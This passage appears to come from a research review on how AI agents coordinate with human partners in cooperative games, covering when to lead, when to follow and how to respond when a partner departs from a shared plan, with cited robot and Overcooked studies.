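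A player can learn a little about its partner's type from one Hi-Lo payoff, though Noichl and Marx conclude that it can learn nothing. If half of all partners are team reasoners who always play high and the rest toss a coin, seeing one high choice raises the chance that the partner is a team reasoner from 1/2 to 2/3. But an agent will learn faster from situations where people who follow the plan act visibly differently from people who don't.

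The simulation also gives some support to the best response. In Hi-Lo, team reasoners had an advantage over players who ignored their surroundings, but the advantage disappeared when the other players could estimate $\omega$ and choose their best replies, and both types then played identically. However, the other players worked out their replies in a model that already included the team's plan, so someone had to do the team reasoning first.

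A stricter alternative is to do one's part only with assurance that the partner will too. Sugden takes this view, which Gold and Colman describe as requiring an $\omega$ of 1. He is concerned that others will take advantage of people who do their part. This matters much less in a common-payoff game, where nobody gains by letting a partner down. Requiring assurance may also leave both players waiting for each other indefinitely.

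The feasible plan has an advantage over the best response because it is based on what a person could do as well as what she usually does. If she can play high, the agent plans for high even if she has always played low. Simmons and colleagues' slow training partners and the better teams in Sheng and Paleja's training pool come close to this, with the better teams standing in for what people can do. In both cases, the designer guesses the limits of what people can do, and a wrong guess can turn the feasible plan back into the ideal one.

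A person also has to know the plan. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied people playing hand-and-brain chess with an AI, where the "brain" chooses which type of piece to move and the "hand" chooses the move. When the AI was the brain, people had to guess its plan. One wondered, "why does it want me to move that piece?", and another started second-guessing their own moves. A partner given only a hint about the next action can therefore be unable to continue the plan, even if she is skilled enough to carry it out.

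### When to lead

In Overcooked, an agent has to convey its plan by starting on it. Suppose the human plays low when left alone, but will follow a visible lead to high with probability $f$. If the agent can't change course, leading pays $10f$, so it beats following only if $f$ is above 0.6. If the agent can back down and still get 6 minus a cost $c$, leading is better when

$$10f + (6-c)(1-f) > 6, \quad \text{so} \quad f > \frac{c}{4+c}.$$

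With a cost of 1, leading is worthwhile if the human follows more than 20% of the time. Many leads in a kitchen are easy to abandon. A chef who has picked up a tomato can put it down again, but can't take it out once it's in an onion soup.

A long partnership lowers the threshold further. Suppose the two players meet $n$ times, and the human either always follows a lead or never does. One failed attempt costs 6 points, while a success gains 4 points in every round. If the agent leads in the first round and gives up if she doesn't follow, this pays when

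$$f > \frac{6}{4n+6}.$$

For ten rounds, that is only about 13%. An agent that will work with someone for a long time should therefore be more willing to lead early than the single-game thresholds suggest.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of leading with 51 people who used a joystick to direct a robot arm toward one of two bottles. Each person chose which bottle to pick up first, and the researchers then made the other bottle worth 11 points and the chosen one worth 10. The robot lost up to 0.32 points for each step on which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person, so the extra point made up for roughly three steps of open disagreement.

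In the robot's model, a person switches to the robot's goal with probability $\alpha$ at each step. If the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are equally likely at first, $\alpha$ averages 0.5. The average falls to 0.25 after the person openly insists on her own bottle once, and to about 0.17 after she insists twice. The robot led while the person seemed likely to switch and gave in otherwise.

With the robot that adapted, 12 of 16 people went for the better bottle at least once, compared with 2 of 17 when the robot only followed. People trusted these two robots about equally. A third robot always went to the better bottle, whatever the person did, and people trusted it significantly less than the one that adapted ($p = .010$). Some of that difference may come from a warning that the researchers gave the first two groups but apparently not the third, that the robot had a mind of its own and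 might not follow their inputs.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar benefits in experiments where people and robots handled objects together or moved past each other. In its bottle example, the robot first moves straight ahead, a low-risk way to test whether the person will follow. A refusal would often do more harm in Overcooked than with the robot arm, because Overcooked players act independently and can block the agent.

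The agent that Biswas and colleagues trained with adaptive partners also learned to lead. When it committed to a recipe first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to that recipe 84% of the time. In a second set of tests, with partners that differed in what they could make, it committed first in 88.1% of games, typically 12 steps before its partner. These partners had learned to follow, so people may follow less often. But the agent did better with people than PACE did, which suggests that an early, visible choice is useful with them too.

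Leading may also raise $\omega$ itself. Gold and Sugden quote notes in which Bacharach gives the example of asking "Would you like to dance?", which can make the other person see the situation as something to do together. An agent that holds out an onion might have a similar effect, but only if it also responds when people offer one in return. Several trained agents mostly failed to respond to such offers.

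### When to follow

The same formulas show that an agent should follow if the person's plan is better, if the person has already refused to go along, if backing down would set the team back a lot, or if the agent's plan is only slightly better. In Coordination Ring, for example, an agent gains almost nothing by insisting on one direction.

But an agent can follow too readily, as Jha and colleagues' CEC agents did. People liked these agents, so a designer who relied on ratings alone would tend to make agents that give way too often.

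*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether an AI model leads at the right times. A model and a human try to reach a target in a maze in as few turns as possible, and the model can move, guide the human or leave the decision to her. The model's route is two steps shorter than the human's, equally long or two steps longer. One measure is how often the model moves first when its route is at least as short, minus how often it moves first when the human's is shorter. A model that always or never moves first scores zero. Four of the researchers were the human players in the 480 games, and they may be easier to work with than people new to the task.

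### After a surprise

When a person departs from the plan, she may have made a mistake, chosen a different plan or reached the limit of what she can do. One departure is usually weak evidence about which of these happened.

Suppose that in the Hi-Lo game, nine out of ten people try to play high but play low by mistake 10% of the time, while the tenth always plays low. After a new partner plays low once, there is a 53% chance that she always does. The chance that she plays high next time is 43%, which is above the 37.5% needed to make high the best response, so the agent should try high again. After a second low in a row, the chance that she plays high next falls to 7%, and the agent should switch. This threshold applies because neither kind of person reacts to what the agent does. With someone who does react, switching to low could teach her to expect low.

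An agent that doesn't learn from its failed predictions about a partner can get stuck in a loop, as the planner with a human model did in 2019. The agent should therefore become less confident in a prediction each time that prediction fails, and eventually try something that doesn't depend on it.

The agent's response should depend on the likely cause of the problem. If the person has started a different plan that is nearly as good, the agent can join in. If she keeps arriving late, the agent should remove from $\Pi_H$ the plans that need her to be quick, since joining in or waiting won't make her faster. If the agent rarely met the situation in training, its estimates of every plan may be unreliable, and the safest choice may be a simple job it can finish alone, away from the person's path.

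Human teams also repair misunderstandings. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a research review, describes how team members watch for signs that they no longer share an understanding, remind one another of what has changed, and sometimes set aside their own immediate goals to get the team back on track. An Overcooked agent can't send reminders, but it could briefly delay its own delivery to do something with an obvious purpose, such as putting a dish next to the pot the person is filling.

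The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work Gold and Sugden discuss, describes people who act together as committed to adjusting their plans to fit each other's as they go, without being tied to one particular plan. An agent designed this way would treat its first plan as a proposal. But Bratman's account doesn't explain how the two players settle on the next plan, so the agent would still need one of the four rules to choose what to propose.
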